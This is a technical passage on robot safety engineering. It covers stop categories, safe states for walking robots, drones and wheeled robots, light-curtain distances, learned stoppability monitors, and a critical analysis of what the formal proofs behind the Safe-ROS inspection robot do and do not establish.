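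Designers can combine the two extremes, using a capable intervention for everyday corrections and a simple one for the safety claim. For example, a robot that obeys the 0.5-metre barrier described above with a gain of 1 slows down early enough to keep stationary obstacles outside the scanner's stop zone at any speed up to about 1.7 m/s. The scanner then has to act only when the filter fails or something appears suddenly.

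This saves work and may reduce accidents. The robot that made 5 demands an hour on a scanner with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 had about 4.4 accidents a year. If a filter dealt with 19 of every 20 of those demands, the figure would fall to 0.22. Under the process industry's rule, though, designers may not claim that equipment that does not meet the safety standard reduces a risk by a factor of 10 or more, so they could not claim a figure below 0.44. They could claim no reduction if the filter and the scanner used the same lidar. The stop zone must also be long enough for the highest speed the motors can reach, since the filter may have failed by the time the scanner has to act.

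## When is a stopped robot safe?

Nearly every intervention in the previous section falls back on a stop if it fails. A stop was enough for the arm in its fenced cell because the arm stayed harmless without power as long as people left it alone. Machinery standards assume this fail-passive behaviour. Ding and colleagues call its absence in walking robots the "fail-passive gap", but other robots that can't safely be switched off pose a similar problem.

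### Three ways to stop a machine

EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The motor maker JVL quotes them in one of its manuals, and Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* gives the same three for the American standard NFPA 79.

| Stop category | Power while stopping | Power afterwards | Example |
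|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Off | Somebody opens the gate of a robot cell |
| 1 | On | Off | A truck brakes with its motors, then cuts their power |
| 2 | On | On | An arm holds its position while a worker loads a part |

A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. It is called "uncontrolled" because friction, gravity and any spring-loaded brakes determine how the machine comes to rest. A category 1 stop brakes the machine with its motors before cutting power, which suits machines with a lot of momentum. Suppose a truck without mechanical brakes is moving at 2 m/s and rolling resistance slows it at 0.2 m/s². After a category 0 stop, it coasts for 10 metres. In a category 1 stop, with its motors braking it at 1 m/s², it stops in 2 metres.

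Category 0 and 1 stops both leave the machine without power, so nothing has to keep working afterwards. After a category 2 stop, the motors and their control software must keep holding the machine still. EN 60204-1 therefore allows an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1 but not 2. The emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850, exempts machines "where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk", according to the scope reproduced by Genorma (2015). A two-legged robot whose stop button cut its power in mid-stride would come close to that description, because it could fall.

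### Where cutting the power makes things worse

A walking robot falls when it loses power. If a stiff robot 1.3 metres tall toppled from upright like a pole, its head would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.3), or about 6.2 m/s, and could strike anyone within 1.3 metres. A real robot would partly fold at the knees and land more softly but less predictably.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes this problem in Digit, the company's two-legged warehouse robot. An early version had a safety controller outside the robot, and when the controller lost contact with the robot, the robot fell. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also acts when the link fails. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the new controller's functions are at performance level d, the second-highest grade. Agility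 still judged this insufficient to protect people nearby and kept every robot it deployed behind barriers.

A category 1 stop helps a walking robot only if the robot ends in a posture it can hold without power. The newest Digit may be able to do this by sitting down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that it avoids people, stops or sits down, depending on the kind of human presence it detects. Once a robot is sitting securely, it is fail-passive again, so it relies on the balancing software only for the few seconds it takes to sit down.

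A drone that loses power falls. From 5 metres it reaches the ground in one second at almost 10 m/s. Hovering avoids the fall, but a battery can sustain it only for minutes.

A wheeled robot does not fall or drop when it stops, but it may stop in a dangerous place. A robot 60 centimetres wide that stops in a 90-centimetre doorway leaves only 30 centimetres for people escaping a fire. Spring-loaded brakes make the robot safe on a slope but harder to push out of the way. It may also stop beside a hot pipe or under a suspended load, and in a radioactive room it continues to accumulate radiation dose. A robot arm may stop with a container halfway to its shelf or with a person's hand trapped under it. The old edition of the emergency-stop standard, ISO (1996), required the stop to override every other function without impairing anything designed to release trapped people.

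### A humanoid in a certified cell

Ding and colleagues asked how much of a humanoid's stop engineers could justify with existing standards. Their robot, a Unitree G1, walks between two workstations along a conveyor, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The conveyor closes off most of the edge of the 3 by 1.5 metre workspace, and a light curtain guards the open side.

When someone interrupts the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated input module passes the signal to a safety controller, which sends a stop message by wireless PROFIsafe, a protocol suitable for SIL 3. The stop itself then depends on the robot's ordinary computer and balancing software, which are not certified, and the motors stay on to keep the robot upright.

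Ding and colleagues compare the humanoid with the Siemens emergency-stop design mentioned earlier. The table gives the design's dangerous failures per hour, calculated under each of the two machinery standards, alongside the humanoid's equivalent parts.

| Part | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Calculable by the same methods |
| Safety controller | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Calculable by the same methods |
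| Reaction | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ (two contactors) | 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ (two contactors) | Unknown (radio reception and balancing software) |
| Total | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | Unknown |

The contactor failure rates differ fivefold between the standards, so the reference design has two totals, equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 or 9,200 years. Both are far below the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The humanoid has no contactors. Because the total is the sum of the components' failure rates, it can't be calculated if one rate is unknown, however good the curtain and the controller are. Ding and colleagues therefore make no SIL or performance-level claim for the complete system.

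They describe the robot's response as "tentatively" resembling a category 1 stop. By the definitions above, it looks more like category 2, since the power stays on after the robot stops. A category 2 stop cannot serve as the machine's emergency stop. If the robot knelt and then switched off its motors, the stop would be category 1.

#### What the tests showed

The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a standstill, depending partly on where it was in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it has to finish the step first, and stopping too abruptly can knock it over. Braking harder usually makes a wheeled robot safer, but a walking robot is safest when it stops as quickly as it can without risking a fall.

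The robot also stayed upright in all 12 of the communication-loss trials described earlier, whose causes ranged from a disconnected antenna to a halted safety controller. If the trials were independent, they show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot falls in at most 22 per cent of such stops. Showing with the same confidence that it meets even the SIL 1 limit of 10 per cent would take 29 trials without a fall. Ding and colleagues plan 20 to 30 trials for each of several other situations, including a person breaking the curtain while the robot walks or picks up the cube, but their results so far cover only lost communication.

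### How far away the light curtain has to be

The light-curtain distance estimated earlier for the fenced cell is a simple case of the formula in ISO 13855 for the minimum distance S:

S = KT + C.

K is the speed of an approaching person, 1.6 m/s for someone walking. T is the time from when the beam is interrupted until the hazard has stopped. C allows for the part of a body that can get through before the curtain detects it. C is 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. For a 30-millimetre curtain, C is 128 millimetres.

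Ding and colleagues give the longest time for each step. For the wireless link, they give both the longest delay they measured and the longest time the watchdog waits before it stops the robot.

| Step | With measured network delay | With watchdog limit |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| Input module | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Safety controller | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Wireless link | 39 ms | 192 ms |
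| Reception on the robot | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Coming to a standstill | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Total, T | 1.12 s | 1.27 s |
| KT at 1.6 m/s | 1.8 m | 2.0 m |

The paper's own total is about 1.1 seconds, which matches the measured delay. The watchdog limit is the better basis for a safety distance, because the network could slow to that limit without triggering a stop. Even 1.27 seconds may be too short, because the slowest communication-loss trial took 1.3 seconds. If the link failed just as the safety controller was about to send its message, the total could therefore reach 1.36 seconds and the distance 2.2 metres.

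These distances are large for a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. If the curtain runs along a long side, every point in the cell is less than 1.8 metres from it, so the curtain would have to stand in the aisle. If it runs along a short side, the robot can work only in the far 1.0 to 1.2 metres, and slightly less once C is added. Faster electronics would hardly help, because bringing the robot to a standstill accounts for nearly four fifths of the longer total.

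The formula also assumes that the hazard stays in place, but a humanoid can walk towards the curtain while the person walks towards the robot. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, and the Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they include a suggested limit of 0.5 m/s near people. At that speed, the gap closes at 2.1 m/s, or by 2.7 metres in 1.27 seconds. Ding and colleagues deal with this by restricting the robot's speed and the points it may walk to.

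All of these figures assume that the robot comes to a standstill within 1.0 second, which is the longest time measured but not a proven maximum. They also assume that it stays upright. If it falls towards the person, it needs up to its own height in extra space.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

A walking robot can stop safely only from some states, just as a Simplex backup can recover only from states in its recoverable region. For a humanoid with 29 joints, nobody can calculate the exact set of states from which it can stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate this set.

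They recorded a G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, walked to another area and put it down. They loaded moments from these recordings into a simulator, triggered the stop program at each one, and noted whether the robot reached a stable standing posture without falling, hitting anything or straining a joint. The network learned to predict the outcome from the robot's state. Most moments are easy to classify, so they repeatedly added new recordings and sampled them most densely where the network had been making mistakes. The network detected 87.9 per cent of the unsafe states after training on 7,339 examples. Sampling the same number of runs evenly used 12,564 examples and detected 89.2 per cent.

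The danger was highest while the robot picked up or put down the object, and lower while it walked. In most failed stops, its feet stayed still while its upper body hit something. The stop program moves the arms to a standard position without accounting for the surroundings, so an alarm that triggers this program could cause the collision it predicted. A second stop program that leaves the arms where they are might prevent many of these failures without a learned monitor.

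The designers can make the monitor more or less cautious. In simulation, three of the settings gave these results.

| Setting | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Intermediate | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Permissive | 81.5% | 98.9% |

At the cautious setting, the monitor raises false alarms in 38 per cent of the states from which a stop would have worked. The robot passes through thousands of states in one run, so with this many false alarms it would seldom finish its task. On recordings from five new runs of the real robot, a monitor trained on real runs correctly classified 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states and 70.0 per cent of the safe ones.

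Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 per cent of unsafe states meets the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. Their miss rate of 0.6 per cent, or 6 × 10⁻³, is within the SIL 2 band for functions that act rarely. But that band applies to the whole safety function, including the sensors, the computer and the stop itself, and the 0.6 per cent covers only the prediction. A failure rate also has to refer to the demands the robot will meet at work, whereas the 0.6 per cent is a share of simulated moments, many of them from the same run, in a test set that the researchers had balanced between safe and unsafe.

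The miss rate also changes with the floor. When Sun and colleagues raised the simulated friction, the share of unsafe states that another version of the monitor recognised fell from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent, so its misses more than doubled. On the grippier floor, the robot's feet no longer slipped slightly as it braked, and it tipped over the edges of its feet in ways that the training data did not include. This is a systematic failure, because nothing in the monitor had broken.

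Three of the four engineers behind the Siemens cell also worked on this monitor. Ding and colleagues make more cautious claims than those in the earlier paper. They write that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate, because it is data-driven. It can still be worth fitting as an extra layer, without counting it in the safety case.

### Bringing a drone home

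For a drone in a mine, the safe state is on the ground at a known spot with its motors off, and the drone may have to fly for several minutes to reach it. The mine-inspection drone mentioned earlier, which retraces its path after losing its signal, comes from the ASUMI project. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists the project's evidence for this return-to-home function: a hazard analysis, safety requirements derived from it, an analysis of dependent failures, and tests with a small commercial drone and a mine simulator that includes people as obstacles.

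Analyzing dependent failures matters because the drone needs its return function just after something else has gone wrong. A collision that breaks the antenna may also knock the camera out of alignment, and the drone then loses both its signal and its means of finding the way back.

The return must also remain possible throughout the flight. Suppose the battery lasts 15 minutes and the operator keeps 2 in reserve. Flying back along the same path takes as long as flying in, so the drone must turn round within 6.5 minutes. If it loses the signal at minute 8, it cannot get home with its reserve intact, however well the return software works. A simple timer can enforce the limit, though headwinds from the mine's ventilation make a wider margin necessary.

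If the drone cannot return, it has to land where it is. That may be acceptable in an empty tunnel but dangerous above a running conveyor or in explosive dust, so someone has to survey the route for landing places beforehand. Cutting the motors in the air is a last resort, for cases such as a drone flying out of control towards people.

### A standard for robots that balance

No published ISO standard covers industrial robots that must balance. According to the proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for personal-care and service robots does not apply in industry. A separate draft for industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, also excludes them.

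The new standard will be ISO 25785-1, which Agility proposed. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft under consultation. It will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they travel on legs, on wheels or by other means. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in mid-2028. A second part will cover how companies install and use the robots.

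The draft will give nuclear operators only partial help. It does not cover hazards related to nuclear environments, ionising radiation, underground use or explosive atmospheres, and it excludes airborne robots and robots that a person drives remotely. A parallel European project, which began in January 2026 according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, has the same exclusions. An operator could still apply the general requirements on balance and stopping to a four-legged inspection robot, but would have to work out separately the consequences of a fall or a long halt in a contaminated room.

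### Writing down the safe state

"The robot stops" is too vague to define a safe state. A usable specification defines where the robot ends up, its posture, what its gripper holds, how quickly it must get there, and what must keep working on the way. It also needs a fallback state in case the first becomes impossible to reach. The table gives some examples.

| Robot and task | Safe state | What must work until then | If that fails |
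|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a locked room | Standing still, brakes on, power off | Brakes | Barrier at the end of the run |
| Wheeled robot crossing an escape route | Past the doorway, then power off | Drive and steering for a few seconds | Stop at once; somebody releases the brakes and pushes it clear |
| Walking robot near people | Sitting or kneeling, then power off | Balance for a few seconds | People far enough away to avoid a fall |
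| Drone in a mine | Landed at its starting point, motors off | Navigation and battery for the return | Land at the nearest surveyed place |
| Arm moving a container | Container on the nearest tray, then power off | Arm and gripper for the rest of the movement | Hold still with brakes and a gripper that stays closed without power |

Each additional safe state adds requirements. A robot that should stop immediately in the room but drive clear of the doorway before stopping has to know where it is, so its position sensor becomes part of the safety function. It also has to keep moving after a fault, even though the fault may be in the drive. It is often simpler to change the task so that one safe state works for the whole mission, for example by sending the robot through the doorway only when the building is empty.

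Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends approving these end states in advance, recording who approved them, and testing them by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments. Random timing is sensible because an engineer who picks the moments may avoid awkward ones, such as when a gripper is half closed or a foot is in the air. By the earlier formula, about 300 such stops without a failure would support a failure probability of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided the random moments match the times when real stops occur. Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. If an operator cancels a task that is going well, for example, the robot can finish its movement before it stops.

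The specification must also define how the robot may start again. Under the 1996 emergency-stop standard, somebody triggers the stop, somebody resets it, and only then can the machine be restarted. The reset only permits a restart, so releasing the button must not set the machine in motion. Ding and colleagues follow this rule. After any stop, their safety controller stays latched until an operator has cleared the curtain or released the button and confirmed the reset on a control panel. The Safe-ROS robot, by contrast, starts moving again automatically.

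On a factory floor, the person who resets the robot should be able to see the whole danger area from outside it. Nobody can see into a sealed room from outside, so the operator needs a camera that does not depend on the robot, or at least recent images from the robot itself. A robot that stops five times an hour would need 120 resets a day, and operators would soon confirm them without looking.

A site could match the restart rule to the cause of the stop. In a locked and empty room, the robot might resume by itself after an obstacle has moved out of its stop zone. After a contact or a fall, an operator would first check the robot and its surroundings for damage. If the safety system had detected a fault in itself, an engineer would have to find and repair the fault before anyone could restart the robot, and the operator's panel should not allow this requirement to be bypassed. In each case,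 the learned controller should make a new plan from current sensor data, because the obstacles and the robot's position may have changed since it stopped.

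## How much of a robot's safety system can be proved correct?

Tests can only sample the situations in which a robot will have to stop, while a mathematical proof can cover an unlimited number of them if somebody has first described them mathematically. Safe-ROS, the wheeled inspection robot with a separate stopping program, is a good case for examining what such proofs can cover, because Benjumea and colleagues published its safety requirement, the main parts of its code and its proofs together.

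### ROS, model checking and deductive proof

The robot uses ROS (the Robot Operating System), a framework that runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. Software built with ROS consists of many small programs, called nodes, which exchange messages over named channels called topics. On this robot, one node publishes laser distances on the topic /scan. The navigation node reads them and publishes velocity commands for the motors on /cmd_vel. More than 1,250 companies use ROS and its community shares over 3,000 packages, but few of the packages come with any proof that they work correctly. Safe-ROS leaves the packages unchanged and adds a small safety program that its designers tried to verify.

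Model checking is an exhaustive search. The tool starts from a program's first state, follows every choice that the program or its surroundings could make, and checks a rule along every path. If a path breaks the rule, the tool prints that path so the engineer can see what went wrong. The search gets harder as the number of states grows. Ten on-off variables can have up to 1,024 combinations, and thirty can have more than a billion, so the method works best on small programs.

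In deductive proof, an engineer writes down what must be true after a piece of code finishes, and a tool tries to derive this logically from the code without running it. A proof of this kind can cover infinitely many inputs, such as every possible velocity command.

### From a hazard to a formula

Safe-ROS started from a hazard analysis of routine inspections in a room that contains radioactive material. One hazard is that the robot hits something, causes damage and spreads the material. The analysis assigns most precautions to the ordinary controller, including a speed limit whose value it leaves blank. It assigns four duties to the safety system: stop when an obstacle is critically close, return to the start when an obstacle comes within another set distance, return when the battery is nearly empty, and leave when radiation is too high. So far, Safe-ROS carries out only the first.

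Benjumea and colleagues set a critical distance of 5 cm, at which the robot "must stop immediately". They did not derive this distance from the robot's speed or brakes. They entered the requirement into FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which accepts a restricted form of English with fields in a fixed order. The requirement became "whenever too_close agilex_agent shall (eventually) satisfy stopped", where agilex_agent is the safety program.

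FRET translated this sentence into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

G(too_close → F stopped).

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "implies", and F means "now or at some later moment". The formula therefore requires that whenever an obstacle is too close, the robot is stopped at that moment or later.

The translation replaced "immediately" with "eventually" because AJPF, the model checker that Benjumea and colleagues used, cannot handle explicit times, although FRET can express deadlines. A robot that hit the obstacle and stopped an hour later would therefore satisfy the formula. The researchers acknowledge that the change is an approximation, made to show that the approach is feasible.

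### One rule and a node that blocks commands

The safety program is written in Gwendolen, a language for programs that store explicit "beliefs", such as too_close, and follow rules about what to do when a belief appears. The safety program's only rule is to carry out the action stop_moving when the belief too_close appears, and then add the belief stopped. The researchers chose Gwendolen mainly because its tools include a model checker, and because its rules are easy to inspect.

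Java code connects the program to the robot. It reads each laser scan, finds the smallest distance, and adds the belief too_close if that distance is below 0.05 metres. When the rule triggers stop_moving, the Java code publishes "true" on a separate ROS topic.

A Python node sits between the navigation software and the motors. It normally forwards each velocity command unchanged, but after receiving "true" it sends zero velocity instead. The navigation software needs no changes to work with the node and cannot override it.

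### What the proofs establish

AJPF runs the Gwendolen program itself, in a modified Java virtual machine that explores all its possible executions. The researchers replaced the lidar data with an artificial environment that supplies beliefs at random. The search therefore covered the program's reasoning but not the lidar or the Java code that reads its data. The search showed that whenever the program believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped.

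This result concerns the program's beliefs, not the robot's motion. The program adds the belief "stopped" immediately after issuing the command, without measuring the speed of the wheels. If the message were lost or the motors failed to respond, the program would still hold this belief, and the formula would still hold.

Such a search is informative only if the environment produces the condition that triggers the rule. The paper's excerpt of the environment's code generates `stopped` at random but has no line that generates `too_close`. The complete code is public, and an assessor should check it to see whether the search included `too_close`.

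The researchers used deductive proof for the Python node. They wrote a model of its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, and Dafny proved three obligations automatically.

| Part of the model | What Dafny proved |
|---|---|
| Start-up | No stop request is in force |
| Arrival of a message from the safety program | The stored request takes the value of that message |
| Arrival of a velocity command | If a stop request is in force, the output is zero; if not, the output equals the command |

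The last obligation holds for every command the model can represent, which no series of tests could show. But Dafny checked a model that the researchers wrote by hand, not the Python version that the robot runs, so the proof would miss a mistake that is only in the Python code. The model also simplifies a velocity to three whole numbers, whereas a standard ROS velocity command has six decimal numbers, three for movement along the axes and three for rotation around them.

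Another gap is that the model produces an output only when a velocity command arrives. Suppose the navigation software sends a full-speed command and then freezes. In the model, a stop request would change the stored value but send nothing to the motors. The real robot might still stop if the Python node sends a zero command unprompted or the motor drive times out. Benjumea and colleagues describe the verified property as replacing "current and new velocity commands", but the three obligations cover only new ones.

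A successful stop takes six steps, and the proofs cover two of them.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The lidar detects the obstacle | Tests |
| The Java code turns a short distance into the belief too_close | Tests |
| The program issues the stop command | Model checking, without a deadline |
| The message reaches the Python node | Tests |
| The node replaces velocity commands with zero | Deductive proof, on a model |
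| The robot stops before contact | Tests |

For a program with one rule, the model checker finds little that an engineer couldn't see by reading the program. It would become more useful as the number of rules grows and they start to interact.

### Tests in simulation and in the laboratory

The researchers first ran the robot in a simulated nuclear waste store. It had to visit three inspection points, avoid walls and storage equipment, and return to where it started. The safety program stopped it so often that they had to adjust the navigation software to keep its routes out of unsafe areas. The program still stopped the robot several times after that, which shows that the ordinary navigation software needed a separate safety check even in a mapped room.

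The laboratory obstacles were cones and barrels. The researchers ran tests with displaced obstacles and also moved some while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

These tests ran all six steps together, including the four that the proofs do not cover. Benjumea and colleagues do not report the number of stops, the robot's speed or how far from the obstacle it stopped, so readers cannot estimate a failure probability from the results. The wording also excludes obstacles that the shared lidar failed to detect.

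### Is 5 centimetres enough?

After an obstacle comes within 5 cm, the robot keeps moving while the lidar finishes its scan, the programs exchange messages and the motors respond. Suppose this takes 0.1 seconds, and the robot then brakes at 2 m/s². At speed v, the distance it needs is

0.1v + v² / (2 × 2) metres,

which equals 0.05 metres at about 0.29 m/s, a slow stroll. At 0.5 m/s the robot needs 11 cm. It would use up the whole 5 cm before the brakes came on and hit the obstacle at full speed. At 1 m/s it needs 35 cm.

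The delay could easily be longer, since a lidar that turns ten times a second can take 0.1 seconds to face the obstacle again. With a total delay of 0.2 seconds, the highest safe speed falls to 0.20 m/s. The stop rule therefore depends on a speed limit, and under the hazard analysis the ordinary controller is responsible for that limit. For the safety claim to hold, the safety system or the motor drive would have to enforce the limit.

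Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a more general form of this calculation. They used KeYmaera, a proof tool for systems that combine a program's step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. For stationary obstacles, the robot must keep a distance greater than

v² / 2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where b is its braking rate, A its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between control decisions, including delays. If A is zero, this reduces to the calculation above. The full version allows for a controller that accelerates until the moment the brakes come on. They also proved versions with a bounded error in the robot's measured position, which adds directly to the distance.

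| Assumptions, with a 0.1 s delay and braking at 2 m/s² | Highest speed for which 5 cm is enough |
|---|---|
| Constant speed until braking | 0.29 m/s |
| Robot may accelerate at 1 m/s² until braking | 0.21 m/s |
| The same, with a position error of up to 2 cm | 0.12 m/s |

For moving obstacles, the proof gives a distance that ensures the robot is at least stationary if contact occurs. With the acceleration above and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, a robot travelling at 0.29 m/s needs 54 cm, so a 5 cm rule gives almost no protection to anyone walking towards it.

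Mitsch and colleagues note that the robot would not be safe without an upper limit on ε, because its control program might never run. A formula that requires a stop only "eventually" sets no time limit. Their proof was inspired by the dynamic window approach, a method of choosing speeds and curves that the navigation software in Safe-ROS also uses. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the method, not to the code in the ROS package.

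#### Where the distance is measured from

The printed Java code compares the raw laser distance with 0.05 metres (5 cm). A lidar measures from its own centre, not from the edge of the robot. If the robot is 60 cm long and the lidar is in the middle, an obstacle touching the front of the robot is 30 cm from the lidar, so the robot would hit it before the reading fell below 5 cm. To leave 5 cm of clearance in front, the threshold would have to be 35 cm, and it would have to vary with direction because the robot is not round. Many lidars also give no reliable readings closer than a few tens of centimetres, so a reading of 5 cm might never occur.

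The robot did stop in the tests, so its set-up must differ from this simple picture. The lidar may have been at the edge of the chassis, other code may have subtracted the robot's outline, or the threshold may have been larger. The paper does not give the lidar's position or minimum range. Neither proof would reveal a mistake here, because the model checker started from the belief too_close and the Dafny model started from the stop request.

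The code also uses the smallest distance in any direction. An obstacle behind the robot can therefore stop it while it is driving away, and an obstacle in front can prevent it from reversing to safety.

### When the stop message does not arrive

In this design the robot moves unless it receives a stop message, so it keeps moving if the lidar stops sending scans, the Java program crashes, the connection to ROS breaks or the stop message is lost. The start-up obligation in Dafny establishes that the node starts with no stop request in force, so the robot can also drive before the safety program is running.

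This turns an ordinary software crash into a dangerous undetected failure. If the Java program crashed once in 1,000 hours, the rate would be 10⁻³ per hour, a hundred times the limit for SIL 1.

A heartbeat design uses the permission signal described earlier, and the robot stops if the signal stops arriving. The safety program sends a "clear to move" message after each scan that shows no obstacle, and the node forwards velocity commands only while the latest message is recent. Any of the four faults above would then stop the robot. The time limit has to run from the scan, not the message, because otherwise a program that had lost its lidar could keep sending "clear to move" based on the same old scan.

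If the heartbeat limit is 0.2 seconds, the robot may travel for that long after the last good scan, which reduces the highest speed for a 5 cm threshold from 0.29 to 0.20 m/s. A shorter limit allows a higher speed but causes more false stops when a busy computer sends a message late. The node itself could also crash, so the motor drive needs a similar time limit for velocity commands. The ROS 2 Safety-Critical Working Group publishes a library of software watchdogs that could provide some of this code, but it is for ROS 2, and Safe-ROS uses the older generation of ROS.

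Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) take an intermediate approach in *ROSMonitoring in Action*. Their monitor intercepts requests for longer tasks, such as driving to a point or moving an arm, and forwards each one only after a separate checking program approves it. A lost reply therefore blocks a new task. In one simulated test, a robot carrying a box received a command to open its gripper after driving two metres. It dropped the box when run without the monitor, but with the monitor it kept the gripper closed and continued to its destination.

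But once the robot has accepted a task, blocking further messages does not stop it. It keeps moving unless the monitor sends a cancellation. The monitor added about 5 to 17 milliseconds to each task in a benchmark whose checking program approved everything, so checking real rules could take longer. That delay is acceptable for a drive lasting a minute, but Paltrinieri and Ferrando consider the present version too slow for many short or frequent tasks.

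### Two accounts of how the robot restarts

According to Benjumea and colleagues, the robot starts moving again when no new stop signals arrive. The Dafny model, however, has no timer to clear a stored stop request. The request changes only when a message arrives, so after receiving "true" the robot stays stopped until it receives "false". The printed Java code publishes only "true".

The Python node may contain a timer that the model leaves out, or other code may send "false". In either case, Dafny has not verified the restart as the paper describes it. A restart after silence would let the robot drive on if the safety program crashed while an obstacle was still in front of it. The model's behaviour is safer and would suit a rule that an operator must approve each restart. A revised proof could add the timer or the operator's reset as an input.

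### What the controller and the safety system share

Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate the two systems fully in a final version, but in the prototype they share a good deal:

- the chassis and motors
- the lidar, and the node that converts its three-dimensional data into the flat scan on /scan
- the computing hardware
- the operating system and Docker, the software that packages the programs to run on it
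- the ROS message system, which carries both the scan and the stop request.

The separation is mainly in the software. The safety program is written in Gwendolen and Java and runs outside ROS, while the navigation software is written in Python and C++. This helps if one of them has a programming mistake, but not if the shared computer freezes or the shared conversion node drops an obstacle from the scan. The proofs also assume that all velocity commands pass through the Python node. In the older version of ROS, any program on the network can normally publish on any topic, so a misconfigured node could send commands straight to the motors.

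The researchers did not verify the operating system, Docker or ROS itself. They suggest that a later version could use a certified operating system, or run the safety program on a small processor with no operating system. Abeywickrama and colleagues report on a workshop that used the same robot as a case study. The workshop's requirements for evidence included tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent, and the prototype could not pass such a test.

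### Proofs that include time, chance and sensing

Other researchers have closed some of these gaps one at a time. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, removes the gap between the model and the code by writing the monitor in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof tool. The program that runs is therefore the one that Rashid proved correct. The monitor uses the distance to a person, the robot's speed and the contact force to assign one of four risk levels. It then selects the mildest permitted response, from carrying on to an emergency stop. Rashid proved, among other things, that the monitor never lets the robot carry on when the rules forbid it.

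The proofs do not establish that the thresholds are adequate, since the user supplies them. If somebody set the stopping distance to 5 cm for a fast robot, every theorem would still hold. They also take the measurements as given and leave out how sensors obtain them. Rashid leaves timing, uncertainty and a connection to ROS 2 to future work.

To use the stopping-distance formula, engineers need a justified upper limit on the delay. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes work by Dust and colleagues that could supply part of it. They model ROS 2 programs as timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks, and use the model checker UPPAAL to check how long messages wait for processing and whether message queues overflow. A later version also covers multithreaded programs and interruptions by the operating system. This would replace "eventually"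 with a limit in milliseconds for the software's part of the delay. Engineers must still add the delays of the lidar and the motors.

A proof about motion also needs evidence that the real robot behaves like the model. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) proved properties of a simplified vehicle following a route, then checked recordings of simulated drives against the proof's assumptions. The drives used the control software of Autoware, an open-source system for driverless cars. The car reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. Position errors of that size may be tolerable on a road, but they are several times larger than the 5 cm margin in Safe-ROS. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that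 not only checks a system but also changes unsafe commands while it runs. In tests on adaptive cruise control, the method took little extra computing time.

Exhaustive model checking soon becomes impractical for a complete robot. In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) use statistical model checking instead. Their tool converts a description of a ROS 2 system, including its messages, timers and random events, into a model, and a checker then simulates the model until there is enough evidence for or against a rule. In one case study with a robot arm, it found problems in less than a second. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that this method can miss rare cases, which are the main concern for a safety function. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million simulated runs without a failure. A computer may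 manage that, but the result depends on the probabilities put into the model.

None of these methods proves that a sensor will detect an obstacle. The proof by Mitsch and colleagues allows for a known error in the measured distance, such as 2 cm. A lidar that misses a glass screen breaks that assumption, and its miss rate limits how reliable the whole safety function can be, however thorough the software proofs are.

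### From stopping to finding the way out

Benjumea and colleagues say their result covers the safety program's internal decisions but not perception errors, message delays or imperfect motors. They add that it does not show that the robot and its safety system are safe as a whole, since a robot can stop in a dangerous place, and that nuclear operators or regulators would have to accept the proof tools. They plan to test the system with deliberate faults, run statistical simulations, improve the sensor models and carry out more physical trials.

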